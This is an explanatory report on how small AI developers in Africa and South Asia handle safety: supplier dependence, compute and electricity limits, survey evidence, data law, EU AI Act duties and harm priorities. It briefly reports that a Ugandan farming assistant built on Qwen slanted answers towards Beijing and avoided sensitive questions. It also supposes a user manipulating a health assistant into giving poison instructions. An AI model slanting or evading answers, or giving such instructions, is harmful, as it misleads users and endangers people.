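# AI safety practices for smaller developers in low- and middle-income countries

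## Who are these developers, and what does safety mean in their work?

AI safety practices are the steps a developer takes to keep an AI system from harming people: testing the system before release, limiting what it will answer, monitoring it in use and correcting it when it fails. Many of the best-known practices were developed at companies that train very large models and employ whole departments to examine them. A small developer is a company, non-profit or research group with only a few to a few dozen technical staff that builds an AI product or a small model. Small developers in low- and middle-income countries, including those in Africa and South Asia, make tools for health, farming, finance and language. Most build their products on a base model, a general-purpose model that usually comes from another organisation.

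A team's options for safety depend heavily on how much of the system it controls. A team that rents a model over the internet cannot retrain it, and a team that scores loan applicants may not use a language model at all. Small developers fall roughly into four groups by this measure.

### Four kinds of small developer

Many teams rely on API access, paying to use a model that runs on its maker's computers. The product sends each user's message over the internet, and the maker returns an answer and charges by the amount of text. The team writes the standing instructions that go with every message, picks the documents that the model may draw on, decides who can log in, and can check what goes in and what comes out. It has no direct access to the model itself and must accept the maker's training data, prices and built-in safeguards. A safeguard is anything that makes a harmful output or action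 less likely, whether inside the model or around it. The maker also decides when to retire a version, after which the team's tests of that version no longer describe the product. The team also loses control over users' messages once they are sent to the maker, which matters when people write about private subjects such as HIV or debt.

Other teams adapt an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. They can keep using the same version for as long as they like, store records on their own servers, and fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller, specialised dataset. The Kenyan entrepreneur Sentai Simons fine-tuned a Chinese model on about 1 million legal files to build JibuDocs, which turns paper legal records into searchable databases. It cost him roughly $25,000 to develop and maintain, according to Xinhua's *Chinese open-source AI helps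 African innovators cut costs, develop local solutions* (2026). Simons estimated that using a commercial service such as Claude, from the American company Anthropic, would have cost more than $1 million. Xinhua does not explain how he reached that figure, but the gap would be wide even if his estimate were much too high.

A team that builds on an open-weight model still inherits whatever the original maker trained into it. Sunflower, a Ugandan system that gives farmers weather forecasts and crop advice in more than 30 local languages, runs on Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. allAfrica's *Les modèles chinois bousculent les géants américains de l'IA sur le continent* reports that Sunflower gave answers favourable to Beijing on China's political system and avoided some sensitive questions, and that its developers turned to a Google model for another project. A farmer asking about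 maize may never notice, but the episode shows that a team can spend months on local data and still ship opinions it did not choose. A separate concern is whether the maker's safeguards survive the same retraining.

A halfway arrangement is to use an open-weight model on somebody else's machines. UDN's *低成本、開放權重成優勢 非洲企業加速採用大陸AI模型*, relaying a South China Morning Post report, notes that Huawei opened such a service in South Africa in May 2026 with DeepSeek, Qwen and GLM models. The team gives up control of the hardware and the data path, but unlike an ordinary API customer, it can take the same model to another host if the first one fails or raises its prices.

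Some groups, many of them in universities, train small models or build datasets. A group might train a speech recogniser for a single language, or collect and label sentences in a low-resource language, one with little digital text or labelled data for training and testing models. It decides whose voices to record, what consent to ask for, how to label the material and what warnings to publish with it. It has to work within the limits of its computers and of any ready-made component it starts from. It also gets little help from anyone else's safety work, because a small model trained from scratch has no built-in safeguards unless the team adds them. Errors made at this stage end up in products whose makers never met the people who did the labelling. Lawrence Nderu, a computing researcher at Jomo Kenyatta University of Agriculture and Technology, wants more of this work. In The Standard's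 *Kenya researchers push African ownership of Chinese AI models*, he argues that African institutions should use foreign open-weight models as a starting point for training researchers and building their own datasets and language benchmarks.

Other developers build predictive tools, which produce a score, a category or an alert instead of text. A credit-scoring tool, for example, uses past records to estimate how likely an applicant is to repay. CEIMIA's 2024 white paper *Responsibly Scaling AI in Africa* lists several local health firms, including Neural Labs in Kenya (medical images), Saratani AI in Tanzania (diagnostics) and IntelSurv in Malawi (disease surveillance). Teams like these usually control the variables, the outcome to predict and the threshold at which the tool raises a flag, but a lender or hospital supplies the data and makes the decisions that follow the score. If a bank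 has never lent to market traders without land titles, its records contain no evidence of whether such traders repay, and careful work on the algorithm can't supply that evidence.

Some firms fit more than one of these categories. The Nigerian company Curacel processes insurance claims and detects fraud. Its chief executive, Henry Mascot, explained in the report relayed by UDN that the company uses GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, for coding, data extraction, classification and customer support, and Western models for harder reasoning and work that demands more reliability. Who controls what must therefore be worked out separately for each part of a product.

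### Which base models start-ups use

Reports from 2026 describe how Chinese open-weight models have become a normal choice for African start-ups. In Xinhua's *Chinese AI gaining popularity in Kenya for affordability, performance, customization* (2026), Michael Michie, whose Kenyan company EverseTech builds AI systems for businesses, said that "most of my clients choose the Chinese one". He cited cost and Kenya's shortage of chips for running AI models, which favours models that need less computing power. Ernest Mwebaze, who leads Sunflower, chose Qwen after his team's tests found it better in Ugandan languages than models from Meta and Google. *Africa's start-ups are building on Chinese AI* (McLeod, 2026) reports that Lexi Novitske, an investor at Norrsken22, has noticed the same pattern and links it to the retreat of private American capital from the continent.

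Price is only part of the attraction. Developers in Kenya, Uganda, Nigeria and Ghana told the New York Times in August 2026 that they saw the choice as between owning and renting, according to the summary in Asharq Al-Awsat's *توسع الذكاء الاصطناعي الصيني في أفريقيا يثير قلق «وادي السيليكون» الأميركي*. Some complained that American companies had little local presence or put them through long vetting, while Chinese programmes offered quick registration, direct support and free computing.

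This evidence is thinner than the volume of coverage suggests. The same few people (Simons, Mwebaze, Michie, Mascot) appear repeatedly, several of the articles retell that one New York Times report, and Xinhua is the Chinese state news agency, with an obvious interest in the story. The most quoted figures are worldwide, with no separate numbers for Africa. Chinese models accounted for roughly half of use on OpenRouter, a platform that offers about 400 models, up from under a quarter a year earlier. They also made up 19 of the 25 most-downloaded open models on the model library Hugging Face. The evidence suggests that Chinese open-weight models are common among African start-ups, especially for cheap high-volume work, and that American models are still used for much of the work where accuracy matters most, but the shares are unknown.

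### Dependence on the supplier

A team that builds on another organisation's model can suddenly lose access to it. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for every foreign national. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by switching both models off for all customers (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026). Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reported on 1 July that Anthropic had restored worldwide access to Fable 5. Its other models kept running, so a start-up using a cheaper Claude model was unaffected. The interruption still alarmed people who had treated American suppliers as the safe option. Kenyan users were among those cut off, and the New York Times found growing concern in Africa about over-reliance on American AI, according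 to Segye Ilbo's *"미국산보다 가성비 좋다"…중국 AI, 빠르게 아프리카 장악중*.

Such an event creates a safety risk for a small team because the team has to replace its model in a hurry. A new base model may refuse different requests, make different mistakes in Swahili or Hausa, and follow the team's instructions less closely. A team that switches models over a weekend won't have tested for these changes before its users encounter them.

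Downloaded weights protect against this failure, since no one can switch off a copy on the team's own disk. But running a model in-house takes skilled staff, powerful chips and servers, so the team comes to depend on hardware and cloud companies instead, as allAfrica observes. Some of those companies are American even when the model is not. Segye Ilbo notes that many Chinese open models run on Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds. The supply of future models is also uncertain, because a team can keep its old copy but has no claim on the next version. An essay from the think tank Brookings on open-access AI in Africa stresses that a model's developers alone decide which parts to share and with whom, and it cites OpenAI and the French company Mistral as organisations that retreated from earlier openness.

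### Computing power, electricity and connectivity

The most cited figures on computing power come from Zindi, a network of African data scientists. *Only five percent of Africa's AI talent has the compute power* (Tsado and Lee, 2024) draws on usage data for 11,000 Zindi members. Of these, 1% had graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that train and run most AI models) on site. Another 4% paid for GPUs in the cloud, and most of them could afford only about $1,000 a month. The remaining 95% used ordinary laptops or Google Colab, a free service with usage limits.

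The 95% figure describes Zindi's members, who are individuals, not funded start-ups. Tsado and Lee may also have an interest in the subject, since Lee founded Zindi and Tsado co-founded an organisation that promotes investment in African computing. They equate $1,000 a month with about two hours a day on an older Nvidia A100 chip. That is nearly $17 an hour, which looks more like the price of a server with several such chips, since single A100s rented for a few dollars an hour in 2024. A team that shops around can probably do more with $1,000 than their comparison implies, including a modest fine-tuning run.

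Buying hardware is harder. *Bridging the new digital divide*, from the mobile operators' trade association GSMA, puts the price of a GPU at 75% of GDP per capita in Kenya and 69% in Senegal, and Brookings adds a figure of 22% for South Africa. Brookings says these percentages are for the A100, but they are too low for that chip. Kenya's GDP per capita is roughly $2,000 a year, and three quarters of that is about $1,500, the price of a good gaming card. The most powerful Nvidia chips sell for as much as $40,000, or about twenty years of Kenyan GDP per capita.

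*Mapping Scientific Computing to Power Research, Big Data, and AI in Africa* (Korir, Mwangi and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer survey of research institutions, conducted in March and April 2026. The researchers received 118 submissions from 28 countries, kept 67 after quality checks, and scored each institution from 0 to 3 on computing, software, connectivity, energy and other dimensions. The average was 1.20, with GPUs, ordinary processors, software and connectivity among the weakest areas. The institutions described themselves, and the researchers recruited them through mailing lists, professional networks and LinkedIn, so groups with no computing at all may well be missing. Many institutions that had hardware lacked people who could run it, which matters to anyone planning to buy equipment.

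Developers who have the money for cloud services cannot always open an account. *Take the Train* (Manouan, Anagbah and colleagues, 2026) points out that cloud companies generally want an internationally accepted card, while only 4.2% of people in sub-Saharan Africa had a credit card in 2021 and few cloud platforms accept mobile money. The companies also set most prices in dollars, so the local bill rises whenever the Nigerian naira or the Ghanaian cedi falls. The paper lists distance as another barrier, citing typical network round trips of 74 to 84 milliseconds from Africa to the big cloud regions, against 12 to 15 in Europe and North America. That delay can hurt a voice product, but hardly anyone would notice it in a text assistant that takes a second or more to answer.

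Power cuts are a more basic problem. In 2022 only 51.5% of people in sub-Saharan Africa had access to electricity, and countries in the region average 87 blackouts a year, against one in North America, according to Brookings. Afrobarometer found in *Digital divide in Africa closing but participation in digitalised economy still uneven* (2025) that four in ten citizens never use the internet, with higher rates among poorer and less educated people. Many of them will probably get answers from a digital health or farming service only through a relative or a community worker.

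Under these conditions, test runs draw on the same $1,000 as product development. A safeguard that depends on a remote server stops working when the connection drops, so the team has to decide in advance whether the product should then stop responding or respond without the safeguard. All of the measurements come from Africa, though. A team in Bengaluru or Dhaka has a different power grid, payment systems and cloud regions, so it can't assume the numbers apply.

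### Safety, model risk and deployment risk

In this setting, safety means preventing harm to users and third parties, with causes ranging from wrong advice to severe misuse. A translation error is a safety failure if it could hurt someone, as a mistranslated dose of medicine could, but only a quality problem if it makes a greeting clumsy. Third parties matter because AI systems often harm people who never used them, such as a person scored for credit or the target of a scam message that someone else wrote with a chatbot.

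AI safety can be divided into model risk and deployment risk. Model risk comes from what a model is capable of, such as deception or help with attacks. Deployment risk comes from how a system interacts with its users and institutions, and includes exclusion and wrong advice in a local language. A rough test is to imagine replacing the base model with a far more capable one. The danger that the model could help an attacker would probably grow, but a clinic with nobody free to see the patients the system refers would still have that problem. The maker of the base model has the most influence over model risk, although a small team also affects it by choosing which model to use and fine-tuning it. Deployment risk is mostly the team's responsibility, because the maker has never met the team's users.

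Many harms involve both the model's abilities and the team's decisions. A scammer who uses a farming chatbot to write fraudulent messages exploits the model's fluency and the team's decision to let anyone use the service without limits. The most serious category is severe risk, meaning the risk of thousands of deaths or the loss of a large share of a country's economy. People who work on AI in poorer countries disagree about how much time a small team should spend on it.

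In an invented example, a team of four builds a health information assistant in Hausa, a major language of northern Nigeria and Niger, on an open-weight model, and 20,000 people use it. The team controls which version of the model it uses, the Hausa material for fine-tuning, the instructions, the checks around the model and the rules for escalation (passing a conversation from the AI system to a person). It had no say in how the model's maker trained it or how much Hausa the maker included. If the assistant misreads a mother's description of her baby's breathing and tells her to wait until morning, that is deployment risk. If a user manipulates the assistant into giving instructions for making a poison, that is mainly model risk, because the capability came with the model. If each user asked one question a week and only one answer in a thousand were dangerous, the assistant would still give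 20 dangerous answers a week.

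## What pushes small teams towards safety work, and what stops them?

A team whose AI assistant gives 20 dangerous answers a week will notice them only if someone checks for them, which takes hours that could go into the next feature. Researchers have studied how developers in rich countries handle that choice, but have hardly studied it anywhere else.

### What developers report doing

*AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (Gao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) is a study of people who build software on other organisations' pre-trained models, as most small developers do. The researchers interviewed 18 practitioners for about an hour each and surveyed another 86. They also sorted 874 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near-harms from AI systems, by type of failure. They recruited 13 of the interviewees by writing to 667 Hugging Face users and found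 the other five through their own network. Only four or five of the 18 worked in small organisations (the paper is inconsistent about one person), and three more worked on open-source projects.

Nearly everyone in the survey agreed that safety matters. The content of fine-tuning data was "very" or "extremely" important to 97% of respondents, and even the lowest-ranked concern averaged 4.21 out of 5. Safety practices were less consistent among the 18 interviewees. Fourteen described testing their models for safety, but only five described reading about a model's known risks before adopting it, and three described working out who the users would be and what would be sensitive for them. Some tested only by asking a few random questions and looking at the answers. Eight interviewees trusted the company behind the model to have dealt with safety. These counts include only interviewees who mentioned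 a practice, so they probably understate how many people do it.

Survey respondents rated how often they carried out each practice on a scale from 1 to 4. Checking the quality of datasets scored highest (3.25), and collecting users' feedback about safety scored lowest (2.86), with 12.8% of respondents never doing it. The low score for feedback is a concern because the incident reports point to problems after release. Half of the incidents involved unreliable models, and 30.9% involved people using a system for something it was not built for or relying on it too heavily. Developers rated that second problem least important. The incident database is skewed because it depends on public reports and features prominent cases such as self-driving cars. It would rarely include a wrong answer in Hausa on somebody's phone, so a small team needs its own feedback channel more than a famous company does.

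The evidence from small firms is mostly anecdotal. An interviewee from a large company had to encrypt datasets before moving them because company policy required it, while one small team had only a verbal agreement to keep devices holding sensitive data in the office. Another interviewee said that "since we are a small company, we don't have a big budget". Yet a small firm that made speech recognition for children in rural areas worked with local organisations to collect a wider range of accents, and retrained its model on them. The firm had a commercial reason, since a product that can't understand its users won't sell. Small teams seem most likely to do safety work when it also improves the product.

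Respondents rated a shortage of people and poor documentation of models and datasets as the biggest obstacles, both at 4.26 out of 5. Lack of money and time scored 4.00, second from the bottom. The differences are small, and the averages pool firms of every size, so small firms on their own might well rank money higher. Small teams can't fix poor documentation themselves and must rely on the maker of the base model to do it.

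### What the wider research covers, and where

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025, each based on interviews, surveys, workshops or similar work with people in industry. Its definition of "responsible AI" includes fairness, privacy, transparency and safety. It found that before about 2022, many developers had never heard of the tools that researchers showed them. In later studies, developers were more often already using such tools, and some companies had created specialised jobs and formal procedures for responsible AI.

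The obstacles have changed less. More than 120 of the papers report that companies prioritize building and launching products over this work, and more than 120 report that the people who do it lack the necessary training. Using a tool without training can make matters worse. One study in the review found developers who ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding them, then picked some to argue that their model was fair.

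The review covers small firms only briefly. Citing six studies, it concludes that start-ups find it harder than large technology companies to secure support for the work. In a 2021 study by Crockett and colleagues, people in small businesses and start-ups accepted that they should check their models for bias, but the pressure to survive left little room for it. Deng and colleagues consider it an open question who in a start-up should take responsibility for this work, and how. Much of the progress they describe (specialist staff, review boards, internal audits) depends on having people to spare, so it offers little guidance to a team of four.

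Of the 161 reviewed studies, 130 included participants from the United States, 62 from the United Kingdom or Europe, and nine from Asia. The breakdown gives no figure for Africa. Another passage in the review gives lower American and British shares, but the overall pattern is the same. Gao and colleagues do not report which countries their participants lived in. Most of the reviewed studies also concern predictive systems rather than the language models many start-ups now build on.

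This evidence therefore doesn't show whether African start-ups test their products more or less than start-ups elsewhere, and no survey supports claims that they neglect safety or are unusually careful. The findings about staff shortages, pressure to launch and badly documented models probably apply widely, since these problems should affect a firm in Kampala at least as much as one in Manchester. The findings about motives are harder to apply elsewhere, because many European developers in the review first met these ideas through the EU's privacy law, and many Americans and Britons through their employers' internal policies. A start-up with four staff and no legal department has had neither experience. The nine studies with Asian participants also can't be assumed to represent South Asia.

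The closest African evidence covers groups other than small developers. *Building Capacity for Artificial Intelligence in Africa* (2025) reports a survey in several countries in which most respondents said their institutions had adopted no AI ethics guidelines or responsible-AI framework. Nearly half were unsure whether their country's AI rules were adequate. The survey covered institutions rather than start-ups, and those without guidelines may still test their systems. In *Nteasee* (2024), a study of what African health experts and the public want from AI, a machine-learning engineer from Zimbabwe complained that African governments were not seriously discussing how to regulate these tools, and considered the delay dangerous. This is one person's view, but it suggests that at least some developers would welcome clearer rules.

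Researchers could close much of this gap cheaply. *Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa* (2026) cites a 2025 count of about 63 AI start-ups in South Africa, 59 in Kenya, 57 in Nigeria and 16 in Egypt, most of which add machine-learning services to existing applications. The total is fewer than 200. The count surely misses some, but a handful of interviewers could reach a large share of the start-ups in these countries within a few months.

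### Clients, funders and certificates

Deng and colleagues list four arguments that persuade companies to support safety work: it can be made easier, it protects profit and reputation in the long run, customers ask for it, and the law requires it or soon will. A small developer with foreign customers often encounters the last two together, in a buyer's questionnaire.

The main evidence on this question in poorer countries comes from Dias's *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, a policy brief from the non-profit Partnership on AI. Dias interviewed 20 people in Africa, Latin America, and East and Southeast Asia who work on assurance, which means assessing whether an AI system is trustworthy and showing the result to others. One said that the companies doing this work in developing countries are mainly those with international clients, and that rules in richer countries, such as the EU's AI Act,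 drive their interest. The claim is plausible, but it rests on one interviewee. The 20 came from civil society, assurance firms and universities, so they mostly see companies that seek outside help and would miss a start-up that tests its own chatbot.

If the claim is right, a Kenyan firm that sells software to a German insurer has a reason to document its testing, while one that serves farmers at home lacks that particular reason. The customers with the least power to demand safe products would then be served by the firms under the least pressure to provide them.

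Funders could supply some of that pressure. They can require a test report or a complaints channel in a grant agreement, just as customers can in a sales contract. For a non-profit with no paying customers, this may be the only outside demand. There is almost no evidence on whether such conditions work. Donors are not among the four motives in the review, as might be expected of research on commercial firms. Deng and colleagues warn of "symbolic compliance", in which an organisation produces the required documents and committees but carries on as before. Donors invite this when they require a safety evaluation but do not pay for testers.

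Some buyers look for a certificate, and the obvious candidate is ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI work. An auditor checks whether the organisation has assigned responsibilities, assessed risks, kept records and reviewed its own performance. The certificate does not show that a particular model gives safe answers in Hausa. Certification bodies quote prices case by case, according to headcount and scope. The organisation also has to write the policies and records before the audit, and the auditor returns each year to check them. In a team of four, this work probably falls to the person who would otherwise be testing the product.

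Finding an auditor can be hard too. One of Dias's interviewees noted that certification bodies in many developing countries lack the money and staff to add AI to their services, and that many of those involved do not yet fully understand the standard. A team may therefore have to hire a foreign auditor and pay in dollars or euros. Gao and colleagues propose a lighter, tiered certificate based on automated checks, which would suit small firms better. Until something like it exists, a small team has little reason to buy certification before a specific client asks for it. It can still adopt the useful habits for free, such as keeping a written list of risks with a named person responsible for each.

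### Data protection law and national AI rules

Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa, Rwanda and India all have a general data protection law, but none had a general AI law in force at the end of 2025. Rwanda adopted a national AI policy in 2023, South Africa issued a policy framework in 2024, and Kenya published a national strategy in 2025. Nigeria's legislature had several AI bills pending. India's government chose in its November 2025 guidelines to rely mainly on existing laws. *Building Capacity for Artificial Intelligence in Africa* cites a count of at least twelve African countries with national AI strategies in 2025, only three of which had fully developed policy frameworks. These strategies are only loosely binding on governments and don't bind start-ups. A pending bill can still influence companies before it passes, since Deng and colleagues found that companies often set up policies and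 roles because they expect regulation.

For now, the law most likely to affect a small team's daily work is data protection law. Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019 and Nigeria's of 2023 require an impact assessment before any use of personal data that is likely to put people at high risk. A health assistant that stores questions about pregnancy or HIV would be hard to exclude from this requirement. Both laws, like South Africa's, also restrict fully automated decisions that seriously affect a person, which directly affects credit scoring. Rwanda's law of 2021 requires firms to store personal data inside the country unless they are authorised to keep it abroad. India's Act of 2023 lets the government exempt start-ups from some duties, and under the rules of November 2025 most of its duties take effect only after 18 months.

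Data protection laws push teams towards only some of the safety work they need. The impact assessment makes a team write down what data it collects, who can see it and what could go wrong for the people concerned. It will not show that the assistant misreads a description of a baby's breathing, so a team can comply fully with the law and still release an assistant that gives dangerous advice.

Data law can also make testing harder. The clearest case in Dias's brief is the Artificial Intelligence Center of Excellence (AICE) Africa, a research organisation based in Kenya. AICE needed data about people in the region to assess AI systems, but Kenya's Act restricted its use of such data, and other countries in the region required the data to stay within their borders. AICE turned to federated learning, which trains a model without moving records from the sites that hold them. Each site trains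 a copy of the model on its own machines and sends only the resulting changes in the model's parameters to a central computer, which combines them and sends out an updated model for the next round. AICE also added cryptography based on blockchain, a shared record that participants cannot easily alter unnoticed.

Dias gives no figure but describes both techniques as extremely difficult and costly. They require every participating site to have a suitable computer, a reliable connection and somebody who can fix the software when a round of training fails, all of which are scarce in the conditions described in the previous section. Dias argues that anonymisation, removing everything that could identify a person, could have given equivalent protection for a fraction of the cost, but that the law did not give AICE that option.

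That argument needs some care. Kenya's Act defines personal data as information about an identified or identifiable person, so truly anonymous records should fall outside it, but anonymity is hard to show. A message that mentions a rare illness, a village and a child's age may identify a family even without a name. Even with federated learning, the parameter changes can sometimes reveal details of the records behind them. AICE's experience shows that strict rules on moving data can make testing too expensive for a small organisation, but not that the protection was pointless, least of all for people whose neighbours might recognise their story. A team like the invented four-person one could avoid the problem more cheaply by writing test questions from scratch with a nurse and keeping users' real messages out of the test set unless there is a clear legal basis for using them.

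### When the EU AI Act reaches a foreign team

The EU adopted the AI Act, its general law on AI, in 2024 and amended it in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows that the law can apply to developers outside Europe. It covers any provider that places an AI system on the EU market or puts one into service there, wherever the provider is based. A provider is anyone who develops a system, or has it developed, and offers it under their own name, whether for payment or free of charge. The Act also covers foreign providers and professional users of a system when people use its output in the EU.

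The Act does not apply to the invented Hausa team if it serves only people in Nigeria and Niger, but it does apply if a charity in Hamburg starts offering the assistant to Hausa-speaking newcomers. It is less clear whether the Act applies if a single user travels to Paris and asks a question there. The introduction to the 2024 Act refers to output "intended" for use in the EU, which suggests that one stray conversation is not enough, but only a court can settle the point. The Act exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research, as well as free and open-source systems unless they fall under its bans, transparency duties or "high-risk" category.

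The duties then depend on what the product does. Chatbot providers must make sure people know they are dealing with a machine, a transparency duty that has applied since 2 August 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* by the law firm COBALT. High-risk systems carry much heavier duties, including risk management, technical documentation and human oversight. NetLaw's *The EU's AI Act Is Already Changing* gives the new start dates for these as 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses that the Act lists, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate. Scoring people's creditworthiness is a listed use, so a Kenyan firm that sells credit scores to a Spanish lender has until December 2027 to comply. A health tool that counts as a medical device may fall under the later date.

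A team that fine-tunes a general-purpose AI model might also worry that it now counts as a provider of one, which would bring a separate set of duties under the EU AI Act. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this happens only in exceptional cases, when the fine-tuning uses more than one-third of the computing that went into the original model. If the team can't find out or estimate the original amount, Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* puts the threshold at one-third of 10²³ arithmetic operations for an ordinary model and one-third of 10²⁵ for the most powerful class.

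A rough calculation shows that small teams are far from the lower fallback threshold. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word), so fine-tuning all of a model with 8 billion parameters on 50 million tokens of Hausa text would take about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations. The threshold is about 3.3 × 10²², nearly 14,000 times as much. Reaching it on A100 chips rented at $2 an hour would cost roughly $150,000, more than twelve years of the $1,000 a month that most African cloud users in the Zindi data could afford.

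However, computing power is only a proxy for the legal test, which is whether the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) stresses that the Commission judges this case by case. The Commission's guidelines do not bind courts. A team whose change met the test would have to document only its own changes and the new training data. If it released the model under a genuinely free and open-source licence, and the model was not in the most powerful class, it would not have to appoint a representative in the EU. It would still need a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data.

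A team can stay well below the fine-tuning threshold and still be the provider of an AI *system*, because it offers a product under its own name. The Kenyan credit-scoring firm would have to meet the high-risk duties even if it had never trained a language model.

The Act's relief for small firms helps European ones most. Small and medium-sized enterprises may use simplified technical documentation, which official assessors must accept, and a more proportionate quality management system. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the 2026 amendments extended these measures to "small mid-caps", which ACT's *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026) describes as companies with fewer than 750 employees and less than €150 million in turnover. A team of four gains nothing from that extension because it already qualified. Small firms also get priority access to regulatory sandboxes,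 where companies can try out a system under supervision and with a regulator's guidance. But the 2024 Act reserved that priority for firms with a registered office or branch in the EU, and governments now have until August 2027 to set up the sandboxes, as the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL notes. The delay to the high-risk rules is probably the most useful concession for a foreign start-up, though Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) points out that the duties have not changed and take a long time to prepare for.

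### Does safety work slow young firms down?

Legal duties may burden small teams more than large ones, because many take about the same time and money whatever the size of the company. If a set of documents takes one person two months, it uses about 4% of a four-person team's working year, but only about 0.02% at a company of 750. A small team has to take that time and money from product development, and a start-up that misses its launch may not survive.

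European lawmakers have largely accepted this. The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, concedes that the original Act's compliance burden was "heavier than expected". The regulation also softens a duty to ensure that staff understand AI, partly because the duty weighed on smaller enterprises. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that the Commission acknowledged, when it proposed the changes, that disproportionate costs could keep smaller companies out of the AI market. ACT, a trade group for small technology firms, had made the same complaint on behalf of its members. Dias found that many policymakers in developing countries also see AI regulation as an obstacle to innovation and adoption.

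This evidence supports a narrower conclusion than people often draw from it. The preamble attributes the extra burden to late technical standards and unprepared national authorities, and the amendments leave the main safety duties in place. A trade group's complaints show what its members dislike but don't measure how many products firms abandoned. Most importantly, the evidence is about legal paperwork, and hardly any of it concerns practical testing, such as a nurse spending an afternoon trying to get bad advice out of a health chatbot. Such testing can be worthwhile even if the documentation rules are too heavy for start-ups.

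*AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries*, a Brookings commentary (Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan, 2025), argues that safety attracts users and investors, because people adopt technology when they trust it to work without hurting them, and investors prefer stable and predictable rules. Its main example is M-PESA, the Kenyan mobile money service, whose security and institutional backing reassured users. Its counter-example is the Bataan nuclear plant in the Philippines, which cost more than $2 billion and never produced power, a failure the commentary attributes to neglect of local risks. It also cites a 2022 ransomware attack that cost Costa Rica about 2.4% of its annual GDP.

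None of this is evidence about AI start-ups, and the examples are open to other readings. M-PESA protected customers' money, but it also belonged to Kenya's dominant phone company and had agents across the country who could hand out cash. It launched in 2007 with only a letter of no objection from the central bank, years before Kenya passed a law on payment systems. That history is much better evidence for careful engineering by the firm than for early regulation. Bataan could equally support the opposite argument, since fears about its safety helped keep the finished plant from opening. The commentary also misstates the cost of cybercrime to Africa in 2021. It gives 10% of GDP, or $4.12 billion, but Africa's GDP was well over $2 trillion, so $4.12 billion would be less than 0.2%.

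A deeper problem with the appeal to trust is that, as Wiaterek and colleagues themselves observe, public trust in AI is already high in many of these countries, and Dias finds that people often rely on chatbots too much. Where people already trust a chatbot, a safer product will not necessarily win more users than an unsafe one, because users can't easily tell the two apart, at least until something goes badly wrong.

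Deng and colleagues provide better support for the commercial argument. In several of the studies they reviewed, teams won resources for work such as explaining a model's decisions once customers visibly asked for it. Safety work pays when the buyer can see it and cares about it, as when a hospital wants test results before signing or a ministry will not renew a contract after a scandal. The speech-recognition firm that collected rural accents gained in the same way. But the buyer is often not the person at risk. A lender may be content with a credit score that leads it to wrongly reject market traders. The traders have no contract to cancel, and many will never learn that a model was involved.

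## Which harms should a small team put first?

In *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, Orembo (2026) argues that international AI safety work rarely looks for harms such as a market trader losing a loan because of a faulty credit score. Orembo, who works at the policy institute Research ICT Africa, was writing after the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026. She accepts that model risks such as deception or help with biological attacks deserve serious attention, but objects that most international effort goes to them while people in Africa already live with deployment risks. She uses the term "slow violence" for these harms, which include credit scores that shut out informal workers, welfare systems that offer no appeal, and medical translation that fails in languages nobody tested.

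She argues that a model can pass every frontier safety test and still harm people elsewhere, because safety rules assume functioning courts, reliable electricity and a press that can expose failures. Most of her examples have no figures. The most concrete is a UN scientific panel's finding that machine translation had rendered "antibiotics" as "insecticides".

Ireri, Abungu and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations*, agree that a test result from one country may not hold in another, but they want Africa-specific tests for sudden, large-scale disasters because infrastructure there is fragile. Only 40% of health facilities in sub-Saharan Africa have reliable electricity, and the region has 1.55 doctors, nurses and midwives per 1,000 people, against the 4.45 that the World Health Organization considers necessary. When an AI system fails in such a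 place, few people or backup systems can catch the error before it spreads. The paper cites no disaster that AI has caused in Africa, so neither side can say how often the harm it fears occurs.

Orembo's complaint is about international bodies, whereas African governments have the opposite emphasis. For *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, Iluobe and Selvan (2026) read 35 official speeches and statements along with national AI strategies. The discussion of safety in them was overwhelmingly about near-term problems such as disinformation, privacy, bias and jobs, with little attention to the dangers of highly capable models. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) likewise collects cases of malicious use that have already happened, such as altered audio clips in Kenya's 2022 election. Iluobe and Selvan regard near-term and long-term risks as complementary,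 since disinformation also weakens the public oversight that might restrain powerful AI. A team of four has to choose between the two kinds of risk, though a government can reasonably work on both.

### What counts as a severe risk

Ireri and colleagues define a severe risk as one in which a highly capable AI model could kill or seriously injure thousands of people, or cause losses equal to 5% of a country's annual GDP. They mean thousands of casualties over months, but they also count hundreds within weeks. They compare these thresholds with recent African catastrophes, such as Côte d'Ivoire's 2010 post-election crisis, in which at least 3,000 people died in five months.

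A severe risk must also involve amplification and suddenness. Amplification means the harm would not have reached the threshold without the AI. Suddenness means the harm breaks with what came before and arrives too fast for ordinary institutions to cope.

The GDP threshold replaces the fixed sums that leading AI companies have used, which run to hundreds of billions of dollars. In a country with a GDP of $20 billion, a loss of $200 billion equals ten years of output. A country's buildings, roads and machines are usually worth only a few times its yearly output, so destroying all of them would probably still fall short of the companies' threshold. A threshold of 5% of GDP would be $1 billion for this country, so a failure that cost it $2 billion would count as severe, even though that is only 1% of $200 billion. Ireri and colleagues make the same comparison for larger economies, where $200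 billion is about 150% of Kenya's GDP but only 6% of the United Kingdom's.

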